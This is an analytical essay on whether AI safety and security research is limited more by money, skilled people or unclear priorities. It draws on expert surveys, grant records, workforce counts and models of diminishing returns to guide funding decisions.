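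Answers from the 42 people who took the optional cybersecurity questions make the claim more plausible. Some expected AI to be very good at exploiting ordinary weaknesses that organisations have failed to fix. One wrote that the highest-risk targets are under-resourced operators of essential services, such as water and rural power, rather than wealthy companies. Installing known protections might help these operators more than new research would. They may still need money, but for staff and equipment rather than research grants.

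### Expertise, testing and several binding constraints

Many respondents to the IST survey also said the government has too few technical experts of its own and depends on companies to tell it what their systems can do. Others said it lacks the capacity to test AI systems independently, partly because of chronic underinvestment. Yet respondents rated testing and evaluation as the most effective way to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. (The report gives the share who rated it highly as 79 percent in one place and 74 percent in another.) The government seems to lack institutional capacity that more money and more skilled people could both help to build.

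Another set of questions covered what would enable or constrain the US military's use of AI. The report calls data architecture the binding technical constraint and bureaucracy the binding constraint on adoption, and it describes workforce literacy and technical talent as a central constraint. Several of these can hold back an organisation at once, but the survey did not test which of them is the bottleneck. The answers also concern military use of AI, so they provide little evidence about what limits AI security research.

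Only one question had respondents divide up money, by allocating 100 points among six combinations of AI with other technologies. AI with software and cybersecurity received 22 points on average, compared with 17 under an even split, and the other five areas were close to an even share. Respondents seem to have a mild preference for cybersecurity, but the question didn't separate defensive research from other uses of AI in software, or cover whether anyone could spend the money well.

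The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026 and closed six days before OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face incident. According to the report, the survey period coincided with some of the most serious AI incidents to date, but most of the cases it describes became public only after the survey closed, so the answers can't show how the incidents changed opinion. In the group of 42, for example, 48 percent said that an operator's chances of regaining control of an AI system in cyberspace depended entirely on how people had built it, and nobody was highly confident. Respondents might have been more pessimistic if they had read about the incidents.

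### Whether security faces the same limits as reliability

The bottleneck probably depends on the stage of the work. *The AI infrastructure security shortlist*, a post about which problems in the field to work on, describes three stages. A policy research organisation identifies a goal, such as protecting model weights, then a technical organisation develops a usable solution, and finally companies adopt it.

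Efforts to develop new protections seem to face much the same limits as reliability research. The post's author thinks the greatest shortage in work on its list of problems is of people with security experience. The Paris Peace Forum considers the combination of machine-learning and security skills the hardest thing to build and keep, and in 2023 AI safety experts ranked information security specialists as the people they most wanted. Tamper-proof hardware for model weights and formally verified software both need people who are rare and expensive. Engineers who could build such hardware may also be the kind of people AI companies hire away from non-profits.

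Adoption of existing protections seems to depend more on institutions than on new laboratory results. Gekker and colleagues write that even where a fix is available, problems with distribution, integration, organisational capacity and cost can delay or prevent its use. They cite a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which 66 percent of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, but only 37 percent had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them.

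Some of the apparent difference between security and reliability may still come from which options the surveys offered and whom they consulted. IAPS left policy out of its list, so its respondents could rate a security area as important but hard to advance, but not choose a national strategy or an information-sharing body. The 2026 exercises included such options and consulted many people who work in or with governments. People who negotiate between agencies are more likely to notice coordination problems than laboratory scientists, who are more likely to notice a lack of funding.

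Reliability research also depends on adoption. A method for monitoring AI agents protects people only once developers use it, and they may decide it is too slow or expensive. Security does seem to depend more on institutions than reliability does, especially where protections already exist. But the surveys of reliability researchers rarely asked about adoption, so the difference may be smaller than these three exercises suggest.

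## Comparing the surveys with one another and with funding and hiring records

The table compares the conclusions that the main surveys and interview studies can support about funding, expertise and research priorities. "Not asked" means that the organisers did not ask directly about the subject, although respondents sometimes raised it in comments.

| Organiser and date | Who answered | Form of question | Funding | Expertise | Priorities |
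|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2017–2019 | 33 to 38 leaders in effective altruism each year | Ratings and trade-offs | Mild constraint | Stronger constraint | Not asked |
| CSET, 2022 | 410 AI researchers in the US | Uses of a larger budget, projects given up | Grants were the most popular form of government help | Hiring was the first use of extra money | Not asked |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, 2023 | 19 AI safety experts | Ratings of outreach, open questions | Views on extra money differed | Security experts most wanted | Some criticised the direction of research |
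| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,329 AI researchers | Five-point scale | Not asked | Not asked | 70% wanted safety research to get more priority |
| Rethink Priorities, 2024 | 25 leaders in effective altruism | Amount of extra money they could use | 11 organisations could use $86 million | Leadership most wanted | Asked about causes, not research areas |
| MATS, 2024 and 2025 | Employers, funders and other experts (54 interviews) | Interviews | Small non-profits lacked money | Too few supervisors | Few people could choose good projects |
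| IAPS, 2024–2025 | 53 specialists | Ratings of research areas | $10 million would help in many areas | Not asked (five comments) | Ranking of 76 areas |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | 59 attendees | Ratings and choices between fields | Not asked | Not asked (memos called talent the limit) | Split over misaligned AI |
| RAND and Irregular, 2026 | More than 20 security experts | Ratings of importance and effort | Not asked | Not asked | Ranking of 68 projects |
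| Paris Peace Forum, 2026 | Researchers and funders in ten countries | Consultation on obstacles | Money misses work between two fields | Few people know both fields | One researcher thought the direction was clear |
| IST, 2026 | 111 national security professionals | Choice of gaps in defence | Not asked | Not asked (comments on a lack of government experts) | Mild preference for cybersecurity |

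No study had respondents rank a lack of money, a lack of skilled people and uncertainty about priorities against one another. 80,000 Hours came closest, because its respondents rated talent and funding on the same scale and, in 2019, could name other constraints. Prolific asked practitioners for their biggest bottleneck, but the answers it reported were mostly technical problems such as poor human feedback. Any claim that experts consider one of the three the main bottleneck therefore relies on combining different people's answers to different questions.

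### Why the answers differ

Much of the difference between the surveys probably comes from the year each was run. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025) describes three rounds of recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In 2021 Zvi struggled to find worthy applications. In 2024 there were plenty, and in 2025 even more, many from organisations that had grown to need more money than the fund could give them. The same person judged applications to the same fund each time, so a different kind of respondent can't explain the change. His standards may have shifted, and the fund supports more than technical research, but the number of good projects seems to have grown faster than the fund's budget.

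Answers also depend on the respondent's position, even within a single year. Manifund expects the Survival and Flourishing Fund to give about $30 million in 2026, slightly less than in 2025, and Coefficient Giving to more than double its spending. An organisation that depends on the Survival and Flourishing Fund could reasonably report a shortage of money, while one that Coefficient Giving has encouraged to expand could report a shortage of people. Policy staff, who usually do neither the research nor the hiring, tend to notice slow decisions and missing rules instead.

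"Talent" has also meant different people in different studies. MATS's interviewees were mostly short of supervisors, one Summit respondent wanted founders, and the five IAPS comments were about top researchers. Coefficient Giving now says it is short of grantmakers, the staff who find and assess projects to fund. These claims are all compatible with a large surplus of junior applicants.

Another cause is the margin that respondents had in mind. Suppose a funder supports only projects that achieve at least 10 units of progress per million dollars, and a research group would achieve 7. The group has capable people and a sensible plan but no money, so it reports a funding constraint. The funder has money but can't find enough projects above its threshold, so it reports a talent constraint. Lowering the threshold to 7 would remove both complaints, but the funder's average progress per dollar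 would fall.

Coefficient Giving does apply such a threshold, and expects to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important projects. Rethink Priorities' 2024 question set a much lower threshold, so it isn't surprising that leaders said a lot of money could be used.

Organisers also had something to gain, since MATS trains researchers, Irregular sells security tests, and IAPS was campaigning for government research money. But conflict of interest seems a weaker explanation than the others, because respondents disagreed even within surveys run by a single organiser.

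### What happened when FTX's money disappeared

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 tested whether money mattered to AI safety research. No other funder was ready to replace the about $30 million that FTX's fund had committed to the field. If other funders had had enough money and time, they could have taken over the best of the abandoned projects, and the research would have suffered little.

This was a large loss at the time. Mendel (2025) says in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that the Coefficient Giving team that funds technical safety research gave $40 million in all of 2024. The comparison is rough because FTX's commitments may have covered several years and some non-technical work.

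Money was plainly the constraint for the people who lost grants, but it is less clear that the field as a whole had too little. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, could draw on a large fortune. However, only one of its employees worked mainly on grants for technical research, and she had started making grants that same month. A colleague later agreed that a lack of grantmaking capacity had limited its funding of this work. More grantmakers might therefore have lessened the shock even without new donors.

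None of the surveys in the table measured funding constraints shortly before and after the collapse. The first survey after it was in 2023, and most of the 19 experts surveyed worked at well-known organisations. A researcher who had lost a grant and left the field would not have been invited, so the complaint about "too much funding" isn't good evidence that the field had recovered.

A similar shock could happen again. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. He suspects that major funders such as Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI. One commenter, who would have guessed higher, reported an estimate of 10 percent from the AI model Claude. Another suggested that the loss might matter less because a slowdown in AI would also make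 safety funding less urgent. That might be true, but the loss would still hurt an organisation that had just doubled its staff.

### Money has grown faster than the number of researchers

Funding, by contrast, has risen recently. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025. The yearly figures in Manifund's list of funders total roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of these figures are guesses, some money is counted twice, and the list covers policy as well as technical research. The $350 million listed for Longview Philanthropy in 2026, for example, depends on the second half of the year matching the first. But even if the 2026 total were a third too high, spending would have more than doubled in a year.

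These figures are mostly commitments, and a grant that pays for three years of work counts in full in the year the funder approves it. The money is also concentrated in a few organisations. Coefficient Giving has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together these come to about $300 million. Researchers unconnected to such organisations may not have noticed that the field has more money.

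Research grants from governments look small beside this. The UK-led Alignment Project has £27 million, of which £5.6 million comes from OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* describes an earlier programme that gave 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. Governments also pay for research at their own institutes, so they contribute more than these grants show.

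The workforce has grown much more slowly. It had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, according to a September 2025 count that is more recent than the estimate in the 2026 review of hiring. The same person's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. Based on the count's fitted curve, the technical workforce grew by about 21 percent a year. The UK AI Security Institute had the most technical researchers, about 50.

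The count is approximate and probably too low. It covers organisations known for safety work, so it misses many academics who study the same problems under another name, and some Chinese groups. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI estimated that it had 18 technical staff, while the count lists 10. These omissions affect the total more than the growth rate, unless the missing groups have grown at a very different rate.

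If the technical workforce grew by another 21 percent, it would have about 730 people in 2026, and Coefficient Giving's commitments would have risen from roughly $600,000 per technical researcher in 2025 to $1.4 million in 2026. No researcher receives that amount, since the money also pays for computing power, training and work in future years, and many researchers work for companies that pay them directly. Still, a change this large makes it more plausible that money was scarcer relative to people in 2022 than it is now.

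It doesn't prove that people are now the bottleneck, because safety researchers might make good use of far more computing power, and each could then usefully spend much more money than before. The count also doesn't separate supervisors from juniors, so it can't show whether the scarcest people are becoming more or less scarce.

*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports an estimate that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, causes of all kinds would receive nearly $40 billion a year in total. Coefficient Giving wants organisations to grow now, partly so that they can use such money well when it arrives. Its leaders evidently expect a shortage of good projects to become a greater problem than a shortage of funds.

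### What calls for proposals show

Grant records can be better evidence than opinions, provided it is clear why proposals failed. If reviewers considered a proposal good enough to fund but the budget had run out, the constraint was money. If a funder finishes a call for proposals with money left over, it lacked good people or projects, or the staff to assess them. A high number of applications isn't enough to show which constraint applies, because most of them may be weak.

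The fullest public record is the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, which covers the first round of the Alignment Project.

| Stage | Proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| First application | More than 800 | About 1 in 8 |
| Full application | 101 | About 3 in 5 |
| Award | 60 | |

The institute judged all the first applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the likely usefulness of the results and the ability of the team. The 700 or so that failed at this stage are weak evidence of a lack of money, since reviewers thought other applications were better. The 41 that failed later are stronger evidence, because the institute's staff had by then helped the applicants improve their plans and budgets, and at least some of the 41 were probably worth funding.

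Whether a lack of money stopped them depends on how much the fund had left, and the public statements conflict. The UK AI Security Institute says £27 million is the total available for alignment research. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) also describes £27 million as money the fund will make available, and mentions a second round. But according to The Alignment Project's website, the first round alone awarded more than £27 million.

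If the website is right, the average award was about £450,000, and funding the other 41 at the same cost would have taken another £18 million, which would fit a funding constraint. If the £27 million also has to cover later rounds, the institute turned down the 41 while it still had money, perhaps because they weren't good enough or because it hoped for better ones in the next round. Publishing the reviewers' scores and the amount left over would show which explanation is right.

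The institute's earlier programme was similarly competitive, with more than 300 applications for 20 grants. It concerned the effects of AI on infrastructure and society, so many of the applicants probably would not apply for alignment funding.

Philanthropic calls for proposals give less detail. Schmidt Sciences chose 27 projects for its first programme, an average of about $370,000 each (*New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research*, 2025). Its 2026 call offered up to $5 million per project. Manifund estimates the foundation's safety budget for that year at $20 million, enough for only four grants of the maximum size. A call like this could easily run out of money before funding every good proposal, even in a year when the field as a whole is well funded.

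Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for proposals, made when it was still named Open Philanthropy, was closer to an experiment. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, the funder expected to spend about $40 million over five months and said it had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. One purpose, according to the announcement, *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, was to learn how much demand there was for such funding. Because the budget was flexible, the amount spent should be better evidence about the supply of good proposals than about the supply of money.

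Mendel wrote late that year that the technical safety team would give over $140 million in 2025. That total includes grants from outside the call, so it doesn't measure how much good work the call attracted. It does suggest that the field could have used much more than the $40 million the team gave in 2024.

### When money waits for someone to spend it

Mendel instead attributes the increase to hiring. The team had tripled its staff in a year, roughly tripled its grants, and thought the impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If so, neither a lack of money nor a lack of good projects had limited its grants in 2024. Good proposals had gone unfunded, or nobody had written them, because the team had too few people to find and develop them.

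Mendel also describes a researcher who asked for $10,000 of computing power. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and the researcher and a colleague ended up with a $1 million grant and founded a company that works on formal software verification. An application record would show only a small request that the funder could easily afford. Another grantmaker on the team added that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability and theory, because nobody else knew those areas as well. Low spending in an area may therefore mean that the funder has no specialist in it, rather than that the area lacks good researchers.

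In May 2026 a member of Coefficient Giving's staff estimated in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and said that if Coefficient Giving hires one fewer, that money usually sits in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving had also closed a call for proposals so that its staff could spend their time designing new projects and recruiting founders for them. The closure would look like a lack of money to a researcher who had planned to apply.

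One reader doubted the claim and named five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that he thought could each use another $10 million. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary recommenders who distribute millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if the recommenders do this well, and that the fund should stop if they do it badly.

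A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied with several reasons why a good organisation can still be short of money:

- It may want other donors so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient Giving, and their money is scarcer.
- It could do useful work with the money, but not useful enough to pass the threshold.
- It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and grantmakers can't keep checking.
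- It may be waiting for a grantmaker to look at its case.

Only the last two are shortages of grantmakers. The first concerns which donors have money, and the second depends on a threshold that Coefficient Giving chose. So the reply explains the funding gaps but weakens the claim that grantmakers are all that is missing. The grantmaker thought that temporary recommenders mostly respond to applications, whereas creating new organisations takes more time and knowledge. Zvi, who has been a temporary recommender, says he could not seriously investigate every promising application despite working far more than the required hours. Quick grants may still be worth making, but some will be mistakes that a slower process would have caught.

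A commenter on Mendel's post attributed the problem to grantmakers' knowledge rather than their number, arguing that most Coefficient Giving grantmakers don't understand the hardest parts of alignment well enough to recognise the best work on them. If that is right, ten more grantmakers with the same views would mostly fund more of the same research. The apparent staff shortage would then partly reflect uncertainty, or at least disagreement, about priorities.

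Both posts are job advertisements, and stressing how much a new colleague would achieve helps attract applicants. The claim that quality held up while grants tripled is especially hard to check, because nobody will know for years how useful the research was. But Manifund's figures make the general complaint believable. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million in 2026 with two staff on AI safety.

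### Applicants, vacancies and pay

The limited hiring records show many applicants for some positions and almost none for others. If Boyd Kane's rejection figure is right, fellowships have at least 20 qualified applicants for every place. MATS had about five prospective mentors for each one it accepted. Mendel, by contrast, was the only candidate left when Coefficient Giving offered him his job. A year later he doubted that it could fill three or four similar posts. In 2026 Coefficient Giving extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

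This pattern fits MATS's account of a field with plenty of beginners and too few experienced people. It also means that the average number of applicants per job would be misleading. If 1,000 people apply for 50 fellowships and 10 apply for 10 senior posts, the average is nearly 17 applicants per position, but the senior posts may still go unfilled.

Vacancies also depend on the employer's standards. According to Mendel, the team looks for grantmakers who could succeed as researchers, and most such people would rather do research. Filling a grantmaking post may therefore leave a research post empty elsewhere. The team was prepared to lower its standards slightly but worried about the long-term effects of lowering them a lot.

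Readers of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* disputed how open these jobs are. One recalled an earlier statement that applicants needed about six years of work experience, and said he had stopped urging friends to apply because such appeals led thousands of able people to put in a lot of effort and get rejected. The grantmaker replied that people straight from university often suited the generalist roles, and gave four examples. Another reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. The grantmaker also said the organisation could take on only so many early-career staff before it needed more experienced managers, the same limit that research organisations described to MATS.

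Founders seem to be scarce as well. In *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving asks for people to start organisations that would work on basic safety problems "that no one owns". Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* puts the funding at up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. A funder wouldn't normally advertise sums like these if enough strong founders were already applying. How many good teams apply, and how many Coefficient Giving turns down, will be better evidence than the memos from the Summit.

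A new institute will test whether money can bring in experienced people from other fields. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, is founding it, and Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million 12 days after their first conversation. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and to have 30 to 100 by September 2027. A hundred would increase the 2025 count of technical researchers by about a sixth. If the institute quickly fills these posts with people who do useful work, part of the talent shortage was a shortage of attractive, well-paid jobs. If it finds the mathematicians but nobody who can direct them towards useful problems, that will support the MATS account.

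Pay is the hardest of these to judge. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for top talent, which suggests it thinks some of them have been losing people over money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that government safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, though he didn't say why. Comparing advertised salaries would probably understate the gap with AI companies, whose employees often receive shares as well. The most useful record would list the job offers that candidates refused, the salaries offered, and the jobs they took instead. The jobs they took matter because someone who leaves a non-profit for a safety team at an AI company is not necessarily lost to the research.

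## How far survey findings can guide the allocation of money and effort

Suppose experts rate a research area 4.2 out of 5 on average, and a foundation wants to use that rating to decide how much money to put into the area. The rating is useful only if the respondents know the area, judge it without favouring their own work, and consider the value of additional funding rather than of the field as a whole. Their answers also have to be right when the foundation spends the money, which may be years later.

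### From an average rating to a grant

Respondents in the 2025 IAPS survey chose which categories to rate, so most of them probably knew those areas well. But setting a budget requires comparing areas, and someone who studies interpretability may have a good idea of what $10 million would achieve there without knowing whether it would achieve more in data-centre security. A funder who compares the average ratings for those two areas is making a comparison that few respondents made themselves.

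The people who know an area best also tend to gain most if it receives more money. O'Brien and colleagues hoped to limit this problem by asking all respondents about fields they worked in, so that any bias would be similar across fields. For example, if one area deserves a 4.0 on both questions and another deserves a 3.5, their promise scores should be 16 and 12.25. If respondents in both areas add half a point to each rating, the scores rise to 20.25 and 16, and the order stays the same. If only respondents in the second area do this, the two areas tie at 16. The bias may well differ between groups, since an academic who depends on grants has more to gain from a high rating than an engineer whose employer funds the work.

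Excluding experts with a stake in the results could make funding decisions worse. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Danielle Li found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. Reviewers can also be biased against work in their own area. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to medical research proposals and found that they gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. A similar effect could explain the low ratings for deep-learning theory in the IAPS survey. Because the bias can run in either direction, a funder can't correct for self-interest by subtracting a fixed amount from every rating.

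Even unbiased experts' ratings can become outdated. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, while the IAPS survey was still open. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have since raised new challenges. If a foundation had read the results in May 2025 and awarded a two-year grant at the end of that year, the funded work would finish three years after the first respondents gave their ratings.

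A funder also has to turn an area into a project, with a team and a plan. Respondents' comments can help more with this than their ratings, because a foundation could write a call for proposals from the comments but not from an average rating of 4.20. On tools for monitoring AI agents, respondents wanted more funding but worried about the overlap with surveillance, and suggested giving priority to monitoring that governments wouldn't directly control. On evaluation methodology, several recommended borrowing from experimental psychology, such as by checking that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Others wanted better software for running tests at scale.

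*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) recommends choosing the form of funding according to how mature the technology is. It suggests small, quick grants for early research, citing an earlier US programme of this kind in which more than 10 percent of projects led to transformative results. Where the technical goal is clear, such as a secure computing cluster for training large models, the government could set up a dedicated organisation or promise in advance to buy the result. Two areas with the same promise score might therefore need different kinds of support, and respondents weren't asked which kind would work.

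### What diminishing returns do to a ranking

The first researchers in an area usually take the most promising projects, so each extra million dollars tends to achieve less than the one before. A simple way to represent this is to assume that an area's value grows with the logarithm of the money spent on it:

value = score × ln(spending)

The value of the next dollar in a research area can be estimated by dividing the area's score by its current spending. If experts give one area a score of 20 and another a score of 13, but the first already receives ten times as much money, the next dollar is worth 6.5 times as much in the second area by this estimate.

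| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20 | 13 |
| Current spending | $40 million | $4 million |
| Marginal value per million dollars | 0.5 | 3.25 |
| Gain from another $10 million | 4.5 | 16.3 |
| Best share of the combined $44 million | $26.7 million | $17.3 million |

The next dollar does 6.5 times as much good in area B as in area A, although A has the higher score. The advantage shrinks as B receives more money, so a $10 million grant does only about 3.6 times as much good in B as in A. A donor would do the most good by giving the first $22 million to B. At that point B has $26 million, its marginal value has fallen to 0.5, and the next dollar does equal good in either area.

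The last row shows that the score still matters. Under the logarithmic assumption, the best budget divides the total in proportion to the scores, so A should end up with more money than B. But the scores alone can't determine where the next grant should go, because that also depends on how much each area has already received.

The size of the effect depends on how quickly returns fall. If value grew with the square root of spending, the next dollar would do only about twice as much in B as in A. If returns didn't diminish at all, A would be the better choice. More generally, suppose marginal value is proportional to score / spending^k, where k = 0 means constant returns and k = 1 is the logarithmic case. With these numbers, B is the better choice whenever k is above about 0.19, so even mildly diminishing returns favor B.

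The formula fails for areas with almost no funding. It gives an infinite return on the first dollar, even when nobody funds the area because the idea is bad. Some work also has a minimum useful scale. A team that needs $15 million of equipment may achieve nothing with $5 million, and the next dollar would then be worth very little until the team has the rest.

A good objection to this example is that the tractability question in the IAPS survey was about an *additional* $10 million, so a respondent who knew how much an area already received should have accounted for diminishing returns. Dividing the score by current spending would then count the same effect twice. If importance measures the value of solving a problem and tractability measures how much of the solution another $10 million would buy, multiplying them gives something close to the marginal value a funder wants to know.

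The reply depends on what respondents had in mind. The importance question was about solving an area's core challenges, whatever the cost. The tractability question was about "significant, measurable advancements", which a team can make in a crowded area as well as a neglected one. O'Brien and colleagues also didn't show respondents any spending figures. Their report mentions that Open Philanthropy had paid out $25 million for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks, and that evaluations receive a lot of attention from companies, non-profits and governments. Respondents still rated evaluation methodology above 4 for tractability. They may have known about this funding and attention and thought there was plenty left to do, or they may have rated the area as a whole, in which case the example applies.

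Better spending data would help settle this, but the available figures are incomplete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimates how the US National Science Foundation divided its AI funding. Robustness received the most, about 6 percent a year, while interpretability and fairness each received about 2 percent. If experts scored robustness and interpretability equally and the agency were their only funder, then under the logarithmic assumption the next dollar would be worth three times as much in interpretability as in robustness. But AI companies and philanthropies also fund interpretability research, so the true ratio could be very different. The share for privacy-preserving machine learning rose from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent. Under the same assumption, and with a constant total budget, the next dollar spent there would be worth a fiftieth of what it was before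 the increase.

The effect of $10 million can also depend on who receives it, and the respondents who thought that sum would bring progress weren't told who would. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British centre's budget. Another $10 million over two years would raise the American centre's budget by half and the British one's by about 6 percent. However, the American centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, so a grant there might add little to public knowledge until that changes.

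A funder should also consider who else would pay for the work. If a company would have paid for a project anyway, a philanthropic grant mostly saves the company money, however highly experts rate the area. Kraprayoon argues that companies will fix failures that lose them customers, such as bad service from a chatbot, but will underinvest in basic research on unexpected abilities or on failures that arise when many agents interact. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer may have an incentive to understate its model's abilities to satisfy regulators, and so may spend too little on finding hidden ones.

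### How well experts judge research

Grant reviewers assess specific proposals and usually have far more information than survey respondents, but their agreement can still be very low. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications and showed no agreement about which were better, either in their scores or in their written comments. They also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

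This result probably exaggerates the problem. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing good applications with each other. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, show that agreement can fall to zero in such a narrow group even if reviewers agree reasonably well across the full range. The research areas in the IAPS survey cover a wider range, but the same warning applies to the top of its list, so experts may agree that monitoring AI agents is a better investment than deep-learning theory without agreeing on the order of the ten best areas.

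Averaging helps when individual judgements are noisy. If the ratings of two randomly chosen experts have a correlation of *r* across areas, a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of *n* ratings:

reliability = *n* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

The reliability of a group's average rating is the correlation we would expect between the averages of two separate groups of that size. If the correlation between two individual raters is 0.2, which is only an assumption, reliability is 0.43 with three raters, 0.56 with five, and 0.80 with sixteen. The IAPS survey had about five assessments per area, which is one reason its exact order is unstable. Averaging over more raters doesn't remove errors that most experts share.

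Forecasts about AI show how large such shared errors can be. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). It asked them when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The institute later reported that the experts had given an average probability of 8.6 percent to this happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Both groups had also underestimated progress on several standard tests of AI models.

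This matters for research priorities because how much an area matters depends partly on what AI will soon be able to do. Someone who expects capable hacking agents only in ten years will reasonably put other problems first, but that advice may be wrong if the agents arrive sooner. The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters on these AI questions, so knowledge did help somewhat. But the institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so a funder couldn't settle disagreements about catastrophe just by listening to those with the best record.

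Predicting what a grant will achieve is also a different task from predicting a test result. Experts may know that a line of work has stalled, or that two good teams lack the money to continue, even if they are poor at predicting how fast AI will advance. The tournament gives more reason to distrust confident forecasts than to distrust judgements about a field's current state.

Health researchers have used rankings like these the longest, through the CHNRI method. Experts propose research ideas, and the scoring criteria usually include whether a study could answer the question, whether the resulting treatment would work, whether health services could deliver it, how much disease it would prevent, and whether it would help the worst-off people. For each criterion, an expert answers yes (1 point), no (0) or undecided (half a point), or leaves the answer blank if they don't know enough. The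 average becomes a score out of 100.

Low scores would be easier to interpret if surveys split tractability into separate criteria. A funder could then tell whether the low tractability score for access control in the IAPS survey reflected doubts about the science, the budget or companies' willingness to use the result.

The method also separates expert knowledge from value judgements. The experts score the ideas, and a wider group, which can include patients or members of the public, may set the weight of each criterion. O'Brien and colleagues mixed the two when they defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. Machine-learning researchers have no special authority on how to weigh lives against money, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest involving the public in future work.

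Samples of the newborn-health experts reproduced much of the full group's ranking. This is evidence that the method gives stable results, but not that it favours the best ideas. Whether it does is hard to test, because ideas with low scores are less likely to get funding and nobody learns what the unfunded ones would have achieved.

### What surveys are good for

Despite these problems, surveys cost little compared with the decisions they could improve. Respondents to the IAPS survey probably spent about 18 hours on it in total. Its authors spent much longer, but even at a total cost of $200,000, the project would pay for itself by making $20 million of grants 1 percent more useful.

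Without a survey, funding decisions usually depend on the judgment of a few grantmakers and the people they happen to know. O'Brien and colleagues argue that without better guidance, funders and newcomers will concentrate on the most visible laboratories and the most popular approaches. An anonymous survey lets less prominent researchers object, and they may know of work that no grantmaker has heard of. Respondents suggested 16 extra research directions, for example. Nobody rated these, so they don't belong in a budget yet, but a grantmaker could look into all of them within a few weeks.

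Surveys also show where experts disagree, which can be as useful as the averages. If everyone rates an area 3, a modest grant will probably bring modest results. If half rate it 5 and half rate it 1, some of them are badly wrong, and a small study to find out which could be worth a lot. For example, a foundation considering $20 million for a disputed approach might first spend $500,000 on a test that supporters and critics both accept. If there is an even chance that the test shows the approach doesn't work, it saves an average of $10 million.

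The averages are more useful for ruling out options than for choosing among the best ones. A funder planning to spend much of its budget on an area near the bottom of the list should at least find out why the specialists rated it so low. The funder may still be right, particularly about long-term theory, which is at a disadvantage in a question about a two-year period.

### Unranked agendas and break-even analysis

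Governments and scientists have also produced research agendas that don't rank anything. The Singapore Consensus (2025), which grew out of a conference of AI researchers in Singapore, divides research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after they are in use. The International AI Safety Report (second edition, 2026), written by a large international group under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the scientific evidence on AI's abilities and risks. It summarises what researchers know about safeguards without recommending particular policies.

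The Singapore Consensus and the report's 2025 edition don't rank the problems they list, which O'Brien and colleagues present as a gap that their survey fills. But an unranked list has some advantages. People who can't agree on an order can often agree that certain problems all matter, and readers won't mistake a difference of 0.1 points for a real one. Such a list also works well as a check for omissions. If a foundation finds that it has made twenty grants for assessing risks and none for controlling systems after release, it should know why, though the reason may be a good one.

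The disadvantage of a long list of important problems is that it can justify almost any budget. A funder with $10 million and 30 worthy topics could give each one about $333,000, which may be too little to do anything well. It could also fund only its three favourites and cite the list in support of each. Surveys do at least make some choices harder to defend than others.

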